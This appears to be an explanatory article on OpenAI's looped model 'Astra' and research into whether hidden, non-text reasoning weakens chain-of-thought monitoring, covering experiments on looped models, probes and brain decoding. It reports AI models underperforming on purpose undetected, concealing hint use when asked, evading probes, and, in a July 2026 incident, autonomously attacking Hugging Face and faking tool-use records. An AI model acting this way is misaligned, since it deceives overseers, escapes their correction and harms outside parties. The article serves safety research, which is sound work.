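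Astra also did well when OpenAI asked it to evade monitors. It could deliberately underperform on tests without a specialised monitor catching it, and in one evaluation, telling it that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it write much less. These tests show what Astra can do on request, but are weaker evidence about what it does unprompted. On OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

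Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the increase. The statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to reason without text, which OpenAI found rose along with that control. Looping could therefore still have contributed to the drop in monitorability by improving Astra's ability to reason without text.

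### Whether a small increase in depth matters

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the reported change might be the "single worst development" for AI safety so far, according to Gizmodo. Other critics worry more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, saying that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

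Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's addresses part of this worry. A 32-layer model that runs twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and nobody has given a good reason to think the first is harder to monitor. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the statement into a number of layers. Companies would also need to agree on what to count, because under the definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a model that encodes its hidden states as ordinary words doesn't count as reasoning in language.

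Even doubling a model's depth could matter. The September blog post cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's no-CoT time horizon. Doubling the layers would then double the horizon about 2.6 times, making it roughly six times as long. The author warns that the estimate is imprecise and that running old layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the post, has asked experts in circuit complexity about limits on depth, and reports that they agree such a limit is of little use unless it is very low.

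Greenblatt's main objection is that Pachocki's statement would be true even if OpenAI had set the model's loop count low for now and could easily raise it. Some research models can be changed this way. Huginn, for example, can run 64 loops even though its training rarely used so many. With an ordinary transformer, a developer who wants more depth has to train a deeper model, which is slow and expensive. Greenblatt asks whether Astra would perform better with more loops after little or no extra training, and whether its design makes a much deeper successor more likely. OpenAI hasn't answered either question in its published reports.

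How much hidden reasoning is dangerous depends on what a model would use it for. In the Hugging Face incident, the models faked records of their own tool use. Greenblatt argues that a model with more latent reasoning could build an elaborate false record without planning it in text. The blog post puts the depth required at 10 or 20 times GPT-4's, rather than twice, but this is a guess.

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki agrees that monitoring is getting weaker but gives three other reasons. Developers have to supervise messages and tool use, and models increasingly mix their reasoning with both, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought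 monitoring with monitors that read hidden states. He also writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Pachocki is familiar with the critics' concerns. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. His explanation also fits OpenAI's finding that no-CoT reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text. But outsiders can't separate the effect of better pretraining from that of looping without a version of Astra that differs only in its loops.

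### A test with more loops

Wang and colleagues came closer to such an experiment with two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. These models can run a different number of loops without retraining, and the researchers ran them with the usual four, then with six and eight. The larger model has 48 layers, so going from four loops to eight raises its effective depth from 192 layers to 384.

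In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as a guess by the user. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. A second model judged whether the chain of thought contained a statement that this information had determined the answer. Like the measure by Guan and colleagues, the score corrects for answers the model would have got right anyway, but it has no penalty for false alarms.

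The researchers also told the models to hide the influence of the guess or condition. The table shows the smaller model's scores when directly instructed to do this, on the three tasks where monitorability fell.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, extra loops made no consistent difference to the scores based on the chain of thought. In one logic puzzle that illustrates the change, the model had to match five students to chapters of a philosophy book, and the prompt told it to use the user's guess but make its reasoning look independent. The researchers counted 22 references to the guess in the chain of thought with four loops, including a remark about how to reach the answer without relying on it. They counted six references with six loops, mostly to check the model's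 own work, and none with eight.

Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the drop. The smaller model wrote an average of 10,276 tokens on the logic task with four loops and 10,592 with eight. Across all tasks and both models, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in length or accuracy.

But the experiment doesn't show that extra loops gave the models more room for hidden reasoning. Under this instruction, the smaller model's average accuracy rose only from 66.7 to 67.2 percent, so the extra depth seems to have added little useful computation. The scores fell when the researchers asked for concealment, so the deeper models may have just followed that instruction better. The logic task also has only 50 questions, and the scores include only the questions where the guess helped at every depth.

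The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal, it scored 78.8 percent on average, and the others ranged from 66.2 to 79.3 percent. Because the models also differ in training, this is weak evidence that looping is harmless, but it suggests that other differences between models can matter more than two loops. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and others that, according to its title, found the opposite, that deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable in one setting.

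### Monitoring a model that writes no steps

Ferreira and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning more directly by training versions of one small model (Llama 3.2, about a billion parameters) to reason in different ways. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and trained every version to exploit such hints. A monitor then had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. Wrong hints would have made detection too easy, because a model seldom arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself.

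They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen case with the behaviour than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows averages for the version that writes its steps and for CODI. "Familiar" questions come from the same collection as those used to train the model, and "new" questions from a different one. All the monitors in the table learned from labelled examples.

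| What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Hidden states of the model that writes steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI's answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI's answer and latent steps, put into words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
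| CODI's hidden states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

With access to hidden states, the monitor did about as well on the latent model as on the model that wrote its steps, and it did better on the latent model when the questions were familiar, everyday ones. Without that access, the monitor had a clearly harder time with the latent model in mathematics. The type of question mattered at least as much as the type of reasoning, since written steps helped greatly with mathematics but very little with everyday questions.

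The written steps helped the monitor in mathematics because they often contradicted the answer, which showed that they had not produced it. In one case, the model worked out 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then gave the hinted answer, 60. Its steps and answer disagreed in 79 percent of the cases in which it relied on the hint, and in 4 percent of the others. On everyday questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hint. When the researchers replaced these explanations with ones from unrelated questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

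The results may not carry over to a large model that is hiding a plan. The researchers tested no looped designs and only one small model, which they had trained to rely on hints. Following a hint also takes a single decision, which a monitor can detect in the hidden states for the answer. Evidence of a long scheme might be spread across many steps.

A monitor that reads text can also work without labelled examples of the behaviour, an advantage that the table leaves out. An off-the-shelf language model, given only a written instruction, scored about 0.88 on the familiar mathematics questions by reading the written steps. The monitors that read hidden states first needed many labelled examples. A developer can make these for reliance on hints, but not for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. A person who reads "Let's sabotage" can recognise the problem without any training.

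### Probes and words for hidden states

A probe is the simplest tool for reading hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the state has some property. For a hidden state of (2, −1, 3) and weights of (0.5, 1, −0.2), the sum is 1 − 1 − 0.6, or −0.6, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35 percent. Training finds the weights that best separate hidden states with the property from those without it. The probes that Ferreira and colleagues used also learned which tokens and layers to rely on.

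A probe can score highly without detecting the model's reasoning. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained probes on a tiny looped model whose input sometimes leaked information that the model could exploit for reward. The probes got a perfect score at every loop, but so did probes trained on the same model before it had learned to exploit the leak, and on the raw input alone. Knowing only whether the leak was present was enough to score 0.99. The probes had detected something about the question and gave no information about what the model did with it.

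Researchers therefore need controls like Fatima's and tests on new kinds of questions. The score of CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74 on new everyday questions, so the probe had partly learned features of one collection of questions. Researchers can also change a hidden state and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose a model must calculate 3 × 400 = 1,200 and then 1,200/20 = 60, and a probe seems to find 1,200 in a hidden state. If researchers swap in a hidden state from a problem with 4 × 400, the answer should become 80. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Bartosz Cywiński and others, who used this kind of swap and found that CODI's hidden states can store intermediate results.

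Another approach is to put hidden states into words. The *logit lens* takes a hidden state that would not normally produce a token and applies the model's last step to it, which scores every possible token. This often gave numbers from the correct calculation on mathematics problems, but mostly uninformative words such as "typically" and "especially" on everyday questions.

SIM-CoT, a second version of the latent model, includes a decoder trained to turn each hidden state into a written step. These steps can look like reasoning but be wrong. For a problem about delivering newspapers, the model gave the correct answer, 193, but the decoder produced steps such as "1980 − 198 = 1710", which is incorrect and isn't part of the solution. On everyday questions, it produced nearly the same empty phrase about "people" every time. The decoder will write steps whether or not the hidden state contains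 any, much as the split-brain patient P.S. explained why he chose a shovel without knowing about the snow scene that prompted the choice.

More general tools use a whole language model as the translator. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained *activation oracles*, which take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in English. Researchers can test an oracle by training a secret into a model and checking whether the oracle can find it when the prompt doesn't mention it. In 2026, Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one network describes a hidden state in words and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. A close match shows that the description preserved a lot of information, but it doesn't prove that the description is true in the ordinary sense of its words, because the two networks could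 learn to use those words as a private code.

Monitors of hidden states can also fail, and Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models changed their hidden states to evade them. Penalising a model whenever a probe flags it could therefore teach it to evade the probe, just as penalising written thoughts about cheating taught a model to hide them.

### Turning brain activity into text

Neuroscientists have a similar problem because they can't read people's thoughts directly. In *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa scanned six people with fMRI while they watched more than 2,000 short videos. A language model turned written captions of the videos into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a linear decoder, much like a probe, learned to predict these numbers from each person's brain activity. To describe a new video, a program built a sentence from scratch by repeatedly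 replacing or adding words, keeping the changes that brought the sentence's numbers closer to those decoded from the brain.

The resulting sentences could be used to pick out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1 percent by guessing. Accuracy hardly fell when Horikawa left out data from the language network. The method also worked when people only recalled the videos, with nearly 40 percent accuracy for the best participants. The descriptions matched less well when their words were scrambled, so they captured some of who did what as well as which objects appeared.

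This is good evidence that brain areas outside the language network hold detailed content that a decoder and a language model can put into words. Because those tools supplied the sentences, the result does not show that the participants were thinking in words. The participants were also watching or remembering visible events, and nobody has shown that the method can recover the steps of a logical argument, which researchers could not check against a video. Translations of hidden states have the same problem, because researchers can best check a translation when they know what it should contain.

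In other ways, models are much easier to read than brains. A researcher can record every number in a model exactly, run the same problem a thousand times and change a single hidden state. An fMRI scanner records only a blurred average of brain activity, and a decoder that works from those recordings needs many hours of data from a cooperative person.

People can also resist having their thoughts decoded. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder for each of three people, using brain scans recorded while each person listened to about 16 hours of stories. The decoders could recover the gist of new stories and of stories the participants silently told themselves. But a decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another, and participants could defeat their own decoder by naming animals in their heads or telling themselves a different story while they listened.
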